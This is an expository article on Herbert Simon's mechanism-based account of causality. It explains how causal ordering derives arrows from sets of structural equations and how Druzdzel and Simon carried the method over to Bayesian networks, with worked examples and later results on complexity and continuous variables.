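# Mechanism-based causality in structural equation models and its transfer to Bayesian networks

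## Equations, Bayesian networks and the question of what an arrow means

Mechanism-based causality is an account of cause and effect in which causal direction is a property of a whole model, not of any single equation in it. Herbert Simon developed it in the early 1950s for the systems of simultaneous equations that econometricians use. Druzdzel and Simon (1993) extended it to Bayesian networks in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*. Artificial intelligence researchers had begun to use these diagrams of nodes and arrows to represent uncertain knowledge, but some drew the arrows as causes while others insisted that an arrow represents only a probabilistic dependence.

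Some philosophers distrusted the word "cause" well before that quarrel. David Hume argued that nobody can observe a causal connection, and Bertrand Russell dismissed causality as a relic of an earlier age, though he later retracted this. Many scientists still prefer to write "functional relation". Simon avoided the difficulty by defining causality inside models and basing the definition on mechanisms, which people often can observe.

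### Systems, mechanisms and equations

A *system* is a piece of the world that one can reasonably study apart from the rest, such as a pendulum, a car or the solar system. A *model* is a simplified description of a system. Its *variables* are the quantities the modeller chose to keep, such as the price of a good and the demand for it.

A *mechanism* is a distinct process in the system that relates certain variables and that someone could change or remove on its own. Druzdzel and Simon give the example of a car's clutch, which couples the engine to the wheels. A person can touch its plates and test it by starting the engine and pressing the pedal. Mechanisms in a society or an economy are harder to observe directly, so the modeller has to rely on tested theory, legal rules such as tax schedules, or general principles like "no action without communication".

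A *structural equation* describes exactly one mechanism. Newton's f = ma is structural if f is a force acting in the system, m is the mass of a component and a is that component's acceleration. The equation p = C₁ − C₂d is structural if a single mechanism ties the price p of a good to the demand d for it. Neither equation has a direction. The second, for example, can be solved for either p or d.

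Whether an equation is structural is a fact about the world, and algebra cannot settle it. Druzdzel and Simon show this with a small model of road deaths, in which d is the percentage of drunk drivers on the road, a the frequency of accidents, and m the share of people in those accidents who die:

$$d = \varepsilon_1, \qquad a + C_1 d = \varepsilon_2, \qquad m + C_2 a = \varepsilon_3$$

The first equation only sets d from outside the system. The second describes how alcohol impairs driving (with a negative C₁, more drunk drivers go with more accidents), and the third describes how accidents cause deaths. Replacing the first equation with the sum of the first and third, m + C₂a + d = ε₁ + ε₃, gives a new set with exactly the same solutions. But read as a mechanism, the new first equation would describe a single process involving drinking, accidents and mortality, and Druzdzel and Simon do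 not believe such a process exists. The new set is therefore not structural, although no calculation could have shown this.

In this model d is an *exogenous variable*, meaning that its value comes from outside the modelled system. The other two are endogenous. Taxes are exogenous in many models of an economy because a government controls them, and the weather is exogenous in a model of crop yields because nothing in the model affects it. Whether a variable is exogenous depends on what the modeller includes in the model. Here, d would be endogenous in a larger model that included the reasons people drink and drive.

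The ε terms are *error variables*, which are unobserved and stand for all the influences the modeller left out. Modellers usually assume that these variables are independent of one another. In *Causality*, a section written for a textbook on artificial intelligence, Pearl (2019) gives an example where rain and a sprinkler determine whether a lawn is wet, and the error variable covers morning dew and firefighting helicopters.

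### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* consists of a directed graph without cycles and a probability table for each variable. A variable's *parents* are those with arrows into it, a *root* has no parents, and a *family* is a variable together with its parents. Each table gives the probabilities of a variable's values for every combination of its parents' values. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, the paper that gave the networks their name, defined the joint distribution of all the variables as the product of these tables:

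$$\Pr(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i} \Pr(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Pearl's lawn makes a convenient example. The season bears on whether it rains and on whether the sprinkler runs, those two bear on whether the grass is wet, and wet grass is slippery. The product is then

$$\Pr(\text{season})\,\Pr(\text{rain} \mid \text{season})\,\Pr(\text{sprinkler} \mid \text{season})\,\Pr(\text{wet} \mid \text{rain, sprinkler})\,\Pr(\text{slippery} \mid \text{wet})$$

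If every variable has two values, the five tables need 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 numbers. A joint table with no structure needs 31.

The saving comes from the independences given by the *Markov condition*, under which each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known. For example, if we already know that the grass is wet, learning the season gives us no more information about how slippery it is. A graphical test called *d-separation* finds every independence that follows from the shape of the graph. Informally, dependence travels along a path between two variables unless something blocks it. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the path. A collider (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless B or one of its descendants is known. So rain and sprinkler are independent given the season, but they become dependent again if we also learn that the grass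 is slippery, since a slippery lawn on a dry day points to the sprinkler.

Chains and forks imply the same independences, so observational data cannot distinguish between them, as the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* points out. A collider implies different independences, so data can distinguish it from both. Data can therefore determine the direction of some arrows but not of many others, provided that the independences in the data reflect the graph and are not numerical coincidences.

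The definition of a Bayesian network does not involve causes. *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) gives a procedure for building a network from any distribution and any ordering of the variables. The procedure takes the variables one at a time and gives each as parents the smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the remaining earlier ones. With n variables there are n! orderings, and each yields a correct network.

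Some variable orderings produce networks that are easier to work with than others. Pearl imagined a set of independent coins and a detector that goes off if any coin lands heads. With ten coins, putting the coins first in the ordering gives ten arrows, one from each coin to the detector. Putting the detector first gives an arrow between every pair of variables, 55 in all, because once the detector has gone off, a tail on one coin makes heads on the others more likely. The second network is harder to work with, but it correctly represents the same distribution as the first.

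### Two variables and two possible arrows

The difficulty is easiest to see in a network with a single arrow from X to Y. Druzdzel and Simon use one in which both variables are either true or false, with Pr(X) = 0.4, Pr(Y | X) = 0.7 and Pr(Y | not X) = 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities of X by the conditional probabilities of Y gives the joint distribution.

| | Y true | Y false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
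| X true | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| X false | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

To turn the arrow round, one needs a table for Y alone and a table for X given Y. The bottom row supplies the first: Pr(Y) = 0.4. Bayes' rule supplies the second:

$$\Pr(X \mid Y) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.4} = 0.7, \qquad \Pr(X \mid \text{not } Y) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.6} = 0.2$$

The reversed network has the same three numbers as the original, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, with X and Y swapped. This is partly a coincidence: if Pr(Y | not X) had been 0.3, the reversed network's numbers would have been 0.46 and, after rounding, 0.61 and 0.22. The two networks would still have shared one joint distribution. Data can only provide evidence about the joint distribution, so even a million cases would not show which way the arrow points. With the original numbers, both networks predict that 10,000 cases will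 include about 2,800 with both variables true, 4,800 with both false and 1,200 of each mixed kind.

This is also true of networks with more than two nodes. Shachter (1986) proved in *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* that an arrow from i to j in any network can be reversed as long as no other directed path leads from i to j, since the reversed arrow would form a cycle with such a path. When the arrow is reversed, i and j each inherit the other's parents, which can add arrows to the graph.

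The two networks give different predictions when someone intervenes, that is, sets a variable from outside. Suppose someone forces Y to be true. If the arrow from X to Y represents a real mechanism, the intervention overrides that mechanism but doesn't affect whatever produces X, so Pr(X) stays at 0.4. If the real mechanism runs from Y to X, forcing Y to be true has the same effect on X as Y becoming true naturally, and Pr(X) rises to 0.7.

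| Probability of X when | Mechanism X → Y | Mechanism Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| one observes that Y is true | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| one forces Y to be true | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If X is a storm and Y is a low reading on a barometer, pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather, and the chance of a storm is still 0.4. If instead Y is a wall switch and X is a lamp with unreliable wiring, flipping the switch on raises the chance of light to 0.7. Either system could have produced the same four joint probabilities. So could a hidden common cause of X and Y with no arrow between the two, in which case forcing either variable would leave the other's probability at 0.4.

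Pearl remarks that most people are uncomfortable when told that Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire are equivalent networks. They know that putting out the fire stops the smoke but clearing the smoke does not stop the fire. Their discomfort is justified, since the networks are equivalent only as descriptions of a distribution, and a distribution alone does not specify the effects of such interventions.

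### The dispute in 1993

Druzdzel and Simon placed Judea Pearl, Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter among those who had associated arrows with cause and effect. They put Ronald Howard and James Matheson, the decision analysts who wrote *Influence Diagrams* (reprinted in 2005), on the other side. An influence diagram resembles a Bayesian network but can also contain decisions and their payoffs.

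The first camp was less settled in its view than this suggests. In 1985 Pearl defined the arrows as signs of "direct causal influences", but a year later he defined them as "direct dependencies" and allowed the name "causal network" only where people perceive the interactions as causal. In other cases, he treated the direction of an arrow as mainly a computational convenience. The 1988 book that Druzdzel and Simon cite, Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, has one section on the "dependence semantics" of Bayesian networks and another on the role of causality.

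*Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, 1988) called its graphs "causal networks", but three contributors to the *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter*, printed with it in the journal, objected to the term. Peter Cheeseman asked researchers to drop the word "causal" unless they meant it, because the paper treated arrows as statements of conditional probability everywhere after the definitions. Ross Shachter called the reliance on causality "unnecessary and potentially misleading". Nanny Wermuth saw no advantage in the term if it meant only a directed relation. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter agreed that readers would take it too literally and announced that they would begin to write "influence diagram" instead, so by 1993 their earlier use of "causal" was weak support for a causal reading.

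The second camp argued that arrows in a Bayesian network are not causes, because Bayes' rule can reverse an arrow but not a cause. The two-node network shows that this is right about the formalism, but the argument does not rule out causal arrows in a particular network. The arrow between storm and barometer can point either way and represent the same probabilities, but only an arrow from storm to barometer correctly implies that pushing the needle does not change the chance of a storm.

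Even people who held the strict view conceded that causes guide how networks are drawn in practice. Shachter and Heckerman (1988), in *A Backwards View for Assessment*, took causality as an undefined primitive and argued that experts find it easier to supply probabilities from cause to effect. Their medical example has two diseases that arise independently, congestive heart failure and a kidney disorder called nephrotic syndrome. Both can cause fluid in the ankles, heart failure also enlarges the heart, and the kidney disorder puts protein in the urine. The model is sparse when its arrows run from disease to symptom, and a doctor can fill in its probability tables. If the arrows run from symptom to disease instead, the model becomes a tangle that they call "intolerably confusing to assess". This is a good reason to start from causes when building a network, but it does not establish which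 arrows in the finished network are causal.

Separate research on discovering causes from data used axioms to connect causality to probability. One axiom was *faithfulness*, the assumption that a distribution has no independences beyond those the graph implies. Druzdzel and Simon thought this too restrictive to define cause, since a causal system can produce an unfaithful distribution, for example when two influences happen to cancel each other out.

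Both camps could work undisturbed for years because much of the work was diagnosis. A diagnostic program computes the probability of each disease from observed symptoms, and any correct factorisation gives the same result. In the two-node network, the probability of X given that Y is true is 0.7 whichever way the arrow points. Predicting the effects of a policy also requires causal knowledge. Druzdzel and Simon give the example of a government that considers banning foods high in cholesterol because people who eat them have more heart disease. The association alone is enough to forecast how much cholesterol people will eat after the ban, but forecasting heart disease requires knowing whether eating cholesterol raises its level in the blood and whether that level affects the heart. Decision analysts could manage without causal arrows because they relied on a human decision maker to know such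 things and build them into the probabilities. A program that devises and compares its own plans has no such person to rely on, so the causal knowledge has to be in the model.

Druzdzel and Simon argued that a Bayesian network, considered purely as mathematics, gives no reason to read its arrows as causes. In their account, the causal reading is correct exactly when each variable with parents and those parents together make up the set of variables in one separate mechanism of the real system, and the value of each root comes from outside that system.

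## How Simon's causal ordering draws direction from a set of equations

An equation such as p = C₁ − C₂d has no direction, whereas causes do. Drink causes accidents, but accidents don't make drivers drunk.

In 2000 a reader of Pearl's book *Causality* drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that A can cause B only if B can cause A, because Bayes' rule and structural equations both work in either direction. Pearl replied in *The impossibility of asymmetric causation* (2000) that the equals sign in a structural equation is symmetric for observations but not for interventions. His example is y = bx + e, where e is an error variable. If we observe that y is 0, we can infer that bx = −e, but if we set y to 0 ourselves, we can infer nothing about x and e.

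This describes the asymmetry but doesn't explain where it comes from, because the modeller chose to put y on the left. The economist LeRoy guesses that economists dislike causal graphs for a similar reason. In a causal graph the arrows are assumed, whereas economists derive their models from assumptions about preferences, endowments and market structure, and no arrows appear in those derivations. Simon's method starts from equations with no preferred left-hand side and derives the arrows from which variables appear in which equations.

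### The structure matrix and self-contained sets

A *structure matrix* is that list in the form of a table, with a row for each equation and a column for each variable. An X means that the variable appears in the equation, and a 0 means that it doesn't. For the model of road deaths, with d for drunk drivers, a for accidents and m for mortality, the equations and their matrix are:

$$e_1: d = \varepsilon_1, \qquad e_2: a + C_1 d = \varepsilon_2, \qquad e_3: m + C_2 a = \varepsilon_3$$

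| | m | a | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0 | 0 | X |
| e₂ | 0 | X | X |
| e₃ | X | X | 0 |

Constants and error variables get no columns. The equations here are linear, but they need not be.

The method works on a *self-contained set* of equations, which has as many variables as equations and no subset with fewer variables than equations. The equations x = 1, x = 2 and x + y + z = 5 meet the first requirement but fail the second, because the first two contain only x. Those two also contradict each other.

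Iwasaki, who in 1988 extended causal ordering to systems that change over time, gives a further condition. For any k equations containing m variables, it must be possible to choose values for any m − k of the variables freely and then solve for unique values of the rest. This excludes pairs like x + y = 3 and 2x + 2y = 6, which have the right number of variables but leave x and y undetermined.

The equations for a system's mechanisms often contain more variables than there are equations. In the road model, e₂ and e₃ describe two mechanisms among three variables, so they have no unique solution by themselves. The modeller completes the set by deciding which variables are exogenous and adding an equation, such as e₁, for each.

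### The procedure, step by step

1. Find every minimal self-contained subset, meaning a self-contained subset with no smaller one inside it.
2. Solve each of these subsets for its variables.
3. Substitute the solutions into the remaining equations, which now have fewer unknowns.
4. Repeat with the remaining equations until none are left.
5. For each subset, draw arrows to its variables from all the variables whose values went into its equations by substitution.

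The rounds give the *causal ordering*. Simon numbered them from zero, so the exogenous variables come out in round 0.

Minimal subsets never overlap, so we can solve those in the same round in any order. Simon proved this in 1953, and *A note on the complexity of the causal ordering problem* (Gonçalves and Porto, 2016) gives a short proof by counting. Suppose two minimal subsets, with r and s equations, share k equations and at least one variable. Because the subsets are minimal, the k shared equations can't be self-contained, so the subsets share at least k + 1 variables. Together they then have r + s − k equations but at most r + s − k − 1 variables, which is impossible in a self-contained set.

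### Drinking, accidents, deaths and seat belts

To illustrate the road model with invented numbers, let ε₁ = 4, ε₂ = 10, ε₃ = 1, C₁ = −3 and C₂ = −0.1.

In round 0, only e₁ has a single unknown, so we solve it and get d = 4. The pair e₁ and e₂ is also self-contained, with two equations and two variables, but it isn't minimal because it contains e₁. Substituting d = 4 into e₂ leaves a as its only unknown, and round 1 gives a = 10 + 3 × 4 = 22. Substituting a = 22 into e₃ leaves only m, and round 2 gives m = 1 + 0.1 × 22 = 3.2.

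| Round | Equation solved | Result | Variable substituted | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | e₁ | d = 4 | none | none |
| 1 | e₂ | a = 22 | d | d → a |
| 2 | e₃ | m = 3.2 | a | a → m |

The causal ordering is d → a → m, which matches what happens when an error variable changes. If ε₁ falls from 4 to 2, drunk driving falls to 2, accidents to 16 and mortality to 2.6. If ε₃ rises from 1 to 2, mortality rises to 4.2 and the other two variables do not change.

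Druzdzel and Simon then suppose that a government makes seat belts mandatory. They add a variable b for the share of drivers who wear them. Belts protect people once a crash has happened, so b goes into the mortality equation, and because the policy sets b from outside, b also gets an equation of its own:

$$e_3: m + C_2 a + C_3 b = \varepsilon_4, \qquad e_4: b = \varepsilon_5$$

| | m | a | d | b |
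|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0 | 0 | X | 0 |
| e₂ | 0 | X | X | 0 |
| e₃ | X | X | 0 | X |
| e₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | X |

Two equations now start with one unknown each. Round 0 solves e₁ for d and e₄ for b. Round 1 solves e₂ for a, and round 2 solves e₃ for m, with a and b substituted in. The result is d → a → m ← b. If C₃ = 0.02, ε₄ = 1 and 80 percent of drivers wear belts, mortality is 1 + 2.2 − 1.6 = 1.6. If 90 percent wear them, it is 1.4. Drinking and accidents are the same in both cases, as expected of a policy that only affects what happens in a crash.

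That conclusion depends on leaving b out of e₂. If belted drivers took more risks, b would belong in the accident equation, and the procedure would add an arrow from b to a. Druzdzel and Simon mention this possibility and another, that drinking might affect whether people buckle up. In that case d would appear in e₄, which would have two unknowns at the start. The procedure would solve only e₁ in round 0, solve e₂ and e₄ in round 1, and add an arrow from d to b. The procedure can't determine which of these models is right.

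The matrix alone determines the arrows, so a modeller can find the causal ordering without knowing the size or sign of any coefficient, or even the form of the equations. The arrow from b to m therefore shows that belts help to determine mortality, but not whether they raise or lower it.

### Variables that have to be solved together

In the road model every round solves equations one at a time, but this isn't always possible. Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Druzdzel, works through five equations with these variables:

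| Equation | Variables in it |
|---|---|
| E₁ | V, W, X, Z |
| E₂ | X |
| E₃ | X, Y, Z |
| E₄ | Y, Z |
| E₅ | V |

Round 0 solves E₂ for X and E₅ for V. After substitution, E₃ and E₄ each have the same two unknowns, Y and Z, so round 1 has to solve them together as a block. Round 2 solves E₁ for W. The graph has an arrow from X to the block containing Y and Z, and arrows from X, V and Z to W. It has no arrow between Y and Z, since neither comes before the other.

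We can also get a graph from these equations by pairing each equation with one of the variables in it, using each variable once, and treating the equation as the one that determines that variable. E₂ must be paired with X, E₅ with V and E₁ with W, but we can pair E₃ with Y and E₄ with Z, or E₃ with Z and E₄ with Y. The first choice gives an arrow from X to Y, and the second gives an arrow from X to Z. Both choices also give arrows in both directions between Y and Z.

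Dash proved that every possible pairing of equations with variables agrees with Simon's ordering, so the ordering doesn't depend on which pairing is chosen. Pairings differ only inside blocks. The proof goes round by round. An equation solved in a given round contains only variables from its own block and from earlier rounds. Each block has as many variables as equations, so the earlier variables are all paired with earlier equations already. The equation must therefore be paired with a variable in its own block.

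Dash and Druzdzel published this correctness result in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2008. It implies that a model without blocks of several equations, such as the road model, allows only one pairing and therefore only one graph. People who agree on the equations, including those for exogenous variables, must also agree on the direction of the arrows.

Pairing is also a much faster way to find the ordering. The obvious way to carry out Simon's first step is to check every subset of the equations. Three equations have 7 non-empty subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, and some scientific models have around a million equations. Gonçalves and Porto proved that deciding whether a set of equations has a self-contained subset of a given size is NP-complete, and concluded that Simon's original procedure is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as NP-complete problems. No known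 method for solving such problems stays fast as they grow.

That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. Simon's procedure needs only the minimal self-contained subsets, not subsets of a given size, and these are easy to find once we have paired each equation with a variable. We draw the arrows that the pairing gives and look for single variables, or groups of variables that all depend on one another, with no arrows coming in from outside. The equations paired with each such variable or group form a minimal self-contained subset.

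The fast method goes back to Pandurang Nayak in the 1990s, and Gonçalves and Porto set it out in full. It finds any pairing with a standard matching algorithm, then follows the arrows to see which variables depend on which. Its running time is at most proportional to the number of variables times the number of X's in the structure matrix. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020) proved in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* that a pairing-based algorithm of this kind is equivalent to Simon's. Causal ordering is therefore practical even for very large models, where checking every subset would be impractical.

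### Why the equations have to be structural

Since the equations fix the arrows, the wrong equations give the wrong arrows, even when their solutions are correct. In Druzdzel and Simon's non-structural version of the road model, the sum m + C₂a + d = ε₁ + ε₃ takes the place of e₁, and the structure matrix becomes:

| | m | a | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ + e₃ | X | X | X |
| e₂ | 0 | X | X |
| e₃ | X | X | 0 |

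The solution is still d = 4, a = 22 and m = 3.2. But no equation has a single unknown any more, and any two equations together contain all three variables. The smallest self-contained subset is the whole set, so round 0 solves everything in one block and there are no arrows.

Subtracting e₃ from the sum would recover d = ε₁. The procedure doesn't do this because it uses only the structure matrix, which doesn't show that the two equations have the same coefficients for m and a.

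This set happens to fail Iwasaki's extra condition, because we can't choose d freely. If we choose d = 7, m + C₂a must be −2 to satisfy the equation for the sum and 1 to satisfy e₃. But if we also replace e₃ with the sum of e₂ and e₃, the new set meets both conditions with the numbers above, even though it isn't structural. It still has the same solution and still forms a single block.

The rewritten, non-structural model is also hard to update, because m appears in two equations and it is unclear which one the new seat-belt policy changes. In the structural model, m appears in only one equation, so the change clearly belongs there.

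Rewriting the equations can also produce wrong arrows. Suppose we keep e₂ and e₃ but replace e₁ with a = 22, which is true in the original model. The procedure now solves for a first and draws arrows from a to both d and m, so in this graph accidents cause drunk driving. In an example from Dash, the first two equations set force to 10 newtons and mass to 5 kilograms. If the third is A = F/M, the procedure draws arrows from force and mass to acceleration, but replacing it with A = 2 m/s², which is just as true, removes both arrows.

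The equation A = 2 m/s² stops being true as soon as someone changes the force or the mass, but A = F/M still holds. Similarly, if the police take half the drunk drivers off the road, there will no longer be 22 accidents, so a = 22 will be false, but e₂ will still describe how alcohol affects driving. So a reasonable test of whether an equation is structural is whether it would still hold if the other equations changed. Applying the test requires an experiment, or enough knowledge of the system to predict its result.

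This is why Druzdzel and Simon call the notion of a structural equation semantic rather than mathematical. They want a modeller to have a procedure, such as the clutch test, to determine whether a mechanism is present and active. Where no such test is possible, theory can support the equation, with or without systematically collected data.

Iwasaki defines a mechanism more loosely, as either a law that describes a physical process or a component that works according to such laws. It must be a "distinct conceptual part" that helps to explain how the whole system works. Two competent people could therefore divide the same economy into different conceptual parts and obtain different arrows. Druzdzel and Simon accept that causal structure is somewhat subjective in this sense, but only about as subjective as science in general, because it depends on the same laws, measurements and approximations.

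### The same equation in different surroundings

Even a structural equation has no causal direction until we know the other equations in the system. Blom and colleagues give the example of a room's temperature, X₁, and the reading of a thermometer in the room, X₂, related by the single equation X₁ − X₂ = 0.

If both variables are endogenous, we have one equation with two unknowns. The set isn't self-contained, so the procedure can't start and we learn nothing about which variable causes the other. If the temperature, X₁, is exogenous, we solve for it first, substitute its value into the equation and get X₁ → X₂. If the reading, X₂, is exogenous, the same steps give X₂ → X₁.

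| Exogenous variable | Result |
|---|---|
| neither | no ordering |
| X₁, the temperature | X₁ → X₂ |
| X₂, the reading | X₂ → X₁ |

Blom and colleagues describe a situation in which an arrow from a thermometer's reading to the temperature would be right. The thermometer is broken, and someone who doesn't know this adjusts the heating according to what it shows.

Dash uses a bicycle to show that the same mechanism can run in either direction, depending on which end someone controls. The chain and gears keep the rotation of the wheel proportional to that of the pedals, W = αP. On the road, the rider sets P, and the pedals turn the wheel. But if the bicycle is on a stand and someone spins the wheel backwards by hand, the wheel turns the pedals.

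In a larger model, changing one exogenous variable can turn several arrows round. Suppose we keep the two mechanisms of the road model, e₂ and e₃, and vary only which of the three variables comes from outside:

| Exogenous variable | Causal ordering |
|---|---|
| d, drunk driving | d → a → m |
| a, accidents | d ← a → m |
| m, mortality | d ← a ← m |

These are the two chains and the fork that observational data can't distinguish. The procedure yields one of them only because the modeller has specified drunk driving as the variable determined outside the system.

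### Does the procedure only return what the modeller put in?

A sceptic might object that the procedure is circular because it can only produce what was already in the equations, which means the modeller must have put the causes there.

Druzdzel and Simon anticipate this objection and reply that a typical equation contains nothing that suggests an asymmetry. The equations for a truss in a bridge, for example, might describe only where it joins the rest of the bridge. What the truss affects, and what affects it, depends on the equations for the other parts. An engineer could write a correct equation for every part without considering the direction of causation, and would then learn it from the procedure.

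The last table is good evidence against the claim that each equation already contains a direction. Equation e₂ is the same in all three rows, but the arrow points from d to a in one row and from a to d in the other two.

The reply is weaker if the objection is to the set as a whole, because choosing the exogenous variables is itself a causal judgement. Druzdzel and Simon made d exogenous because they believed that neither of the other variables could affect it, which is a causal belief. In Blom and colleagues' version of the method, the modeller assumes that endogenous variables do not cause exogenous ones, and they describe this as the only causal background knowledge in the formal model. The notion of a mechanism is arguably partly causal too, since a mechanism is something that a person can change or remove on its own.

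Simon's method needs causal assumptions to reach causal conclusions, so it can't define causation in wholly non-causal terms. But it can draw many conclusions from few assumptions. In the road model, one judgement about drunk driving and two equations without a direction are enough to fix both arrows. In Dash's example, the modeller has to decide only that X and V come from outside the model. The procedure then shows that Y and Z have to be solved together and that W comes last. These results follow from what the modeller wrote down, but in a model with thousands of equations nobody could find them by inspection.

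### Simon's papers and the exchange with Wold

Simon developed causal ordering when many philosophers and economists avoided talking about causes. According to Fennell (2005), in *A Philosophical Analysis of Causality in Econometrics*, the logical positivists, who dominated philosophy in the first half of the twentieth century, regarded such talk as unverifiable metaphysics. For a few years around 1950, however, some papers on econometric method, including Simon's, used the word "cause" freely. Fennell thinks Simon shared the empiricism of the period and wanted to make causal order respectable by tying it to operations a scientist could carry out.

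Simon set out the idea in three papers. *On the Definition of the Causal Relation* (1952), written for philosophers, applied it to statements of logic. *Causal Ordering and Identifiability* (1953) gave the procedure for linear equations without error variables. It appeared in a volume from the Cowles Commission, the research group that did much to establish structural models in economics. A 1954 paper on spurious correlation added the error variables.

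The second half of the 1953 title refers to a separate problem, identifiability. A coefficient is identifiable if one can work out its value from observations, and econometricians were looking for conditions under which this is possible. Simon linked those conditions closely to causal order. Fennell reports the economist Kevin Hoover's view that this link unintentionally led econometricians to treat the conditions for identifiability, which they could state without mentioning causes, as an acceptable substitute for discussing causes. In Hoover's words, causal language then "simply faded away".

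Simon's main exchange over the definition was with Herman Wold, a statistician and econometrician. In *Causality and Econometrics*, Wold (1954) called the concept of causality indispensable to all science. He blamed the long philosophical controversy on dubious "laws of causality", such as the claim that everything has a cause, rather than the concept itself. A year later, *Econometrica* printed a three-page comment by Simon (1955), followed by a two-page answer from Wold (1955), both also titled *Causality and Econometrics*.

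Dash traces two disagreements between Simon and Wold to their different definitions of causality. One is about how to represent an intervention. Wold's 1954 paper contains an early form of the rule behind the do-operator, under which the modeller sets a variable from outside by replacing the equation that determines it. Simon's approach allowed the modeller to replace a different equation if the situation called for it. With the bicycle on its stand, for example, someone who turns the wheel by hand has to let the pedals go, so the new equation for the wheel replaces the old equation for the pedals, and W = αP stays in the model.

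The other disagreement was over Wold's objection to treating an "equilibrium" relationship as causal. In Dash's reading, Wold never defined the term precisely. He can't have meant every relationship that leaves out time, because he accepted some of those. Dash's results partly support Wold, since they show that some equilibrium models, including one of a gas under a piston, give wrong predictions about interventions, while others give correct ones.

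## Rewriting any Bayesian network as a set of equations

Simon's procedure needs equations, but a Bayesian network contains probability tables. A doctor may know that 70 percent of patients with a certain disease develop a symptom without knowing a function that relates the two. Druzdzel and Simon saw Bayesian networks as a way to model systems in which people know something about the mechanisms and the statistics but not the exact form of the interactions. Before they could apply causal ordering to a network, they had to show that equations can reproduce its probabilities.

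They prove in Theorem 1 that for every Bayesian network with discrete variables, there is a set of simultaneous equations that contains all the network's variables and gives them the same joint distribution. The proof shows how to write the equations.

### One equation and one error variable for each table

The recipe gives each variable an equation with its own error variable ε. The errors are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For any probability p, the event ε ≤ p therefore has probability p. For example, an error is at most 0.7 with probability 0.7.

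A root is true if its error is at or below the root's probability, and false if the error is above it. A variable with parents has a separate threshold for each combination of their values, equal to the probability in that row of its table. For the two-node network, where Pr(X) = 0.4, Pr(Y | X) = 0.7 and Pr(Y | not X) = 0.2, the equations are:

$$x = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } \varepsilon_x \le 0.4 \\ \text{false} & \text{if } \varepsilon_x > 0.4 \end{cases}$$

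$$y = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } x \text{ is true and } \varepsilon_y \le 0.7, \text{ or } x \text{ is false and } \varepsilon_y \le 0.2 \\ \text{false} & \text{if } x \text{ is true and } \varepsilon_y > 0.7, \text{ or } x \text{ is false and } \varepsilon_y > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

All the randomness is in the errors. If εₓ = 0.3 and ε_y = 0.5, then X is true, the threshold for Y is 0.7, and Y is true. If εₓ = 0.6 and ε_y is still 0.5, then X is false, the threshold for Y drops to 0.2, and Y is false.

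Both variables are true when εₓ is at most 0.4 and ε_y is at most 0.7, which has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The other three combinations have probabilities 0.12, 0.12 and 0.48, as in the network.

We can multiply these probabilities only because the errors are independent. If both equations shared a single error ε, X and Y would both be true whenever ε was at most 0.4, since ε would then also be below 0.7. Both would be false whenever ε was above 0.4. Y would therefore always match X, and Pr(Y | X) would be 1 instead of 0.7.

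In a larger network, we can check the variables one at a time, parents first. The earlier variables depend only on their own errors, so their values give no information about the error of the next variable. The probability that the next variable is true, given all the earlier ones, is therefore the threshold for its parents' values. Multiplying these probabilities gives the product that defines the network.

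The equations are no more compact than the tables. The equation for a variable with n two-valued parents has 2ⁿ thresholds, one for each row of the variable's table, so the equation for wet grass in Pearl's lawn example would have four.

The theorem doesn't hold in the other direction. Druzdzel and Simon point out that some sets of equations contain feedback loops, which a Bayesian network can't represent because its graph has no cycles.

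### Variables with more than two values

Druzdzel and Simon wrote out the proof for two-valued variables and called the extension to more outcomes straightforward. It only requires cutting the interval from 0 to 1 into more pieces. For example, if traffic is light, moderate or heavy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cuts are at 0.5 and 0.8.

They expected the theorem to hold for continuous variables too, but left the proof open. It does hold. Forré and Mooij (2025), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality*, prove it with the quantile function, which replaces the finite list of cuts. If z stands for the values of Y's parents, the function is

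$$R(e \mid z) = \text{the smallest } y \text{ for which } \Pr(Y \le y \mid z) \ge e$$

and the equation for Y is y = R(ε | z). Suppose, for example, that the wait for a bus follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes on weekdays and 20 on Sundays. The equation is then y = −μ ln(1 − ε), where μ is the mean for that day. An error of 0.5 gives a wait of 6.9 minutes on a weekday and 13.9 on a Sunday.

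The proof uses the fact that R(ε | z) is at most y exactly when ε is at most Pr(Y ≤ y | z). Since ε is uniform, this happens with probability Pr(Y ≤ y | z), which is the probability that the equation has to reproduce. The proof also works if some individual values of Y have positive probability. For example, if 60 percent of days are dry, every error up to 0.6 gives a rainfall of zero.

Forré and Mooij then extend the result to all "standard measurable spaces" by coding the values as points on a number line. These spaces cover practically every kind of variable a modeller would use. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, derive the same equations from the functional representation lemma, a textbook result, and cite the 1993 paper for a similar construction in the discrete case. Forré and Mooij describe the results they generalise as folklore, so probabilists may well have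 known the answer in 1993.

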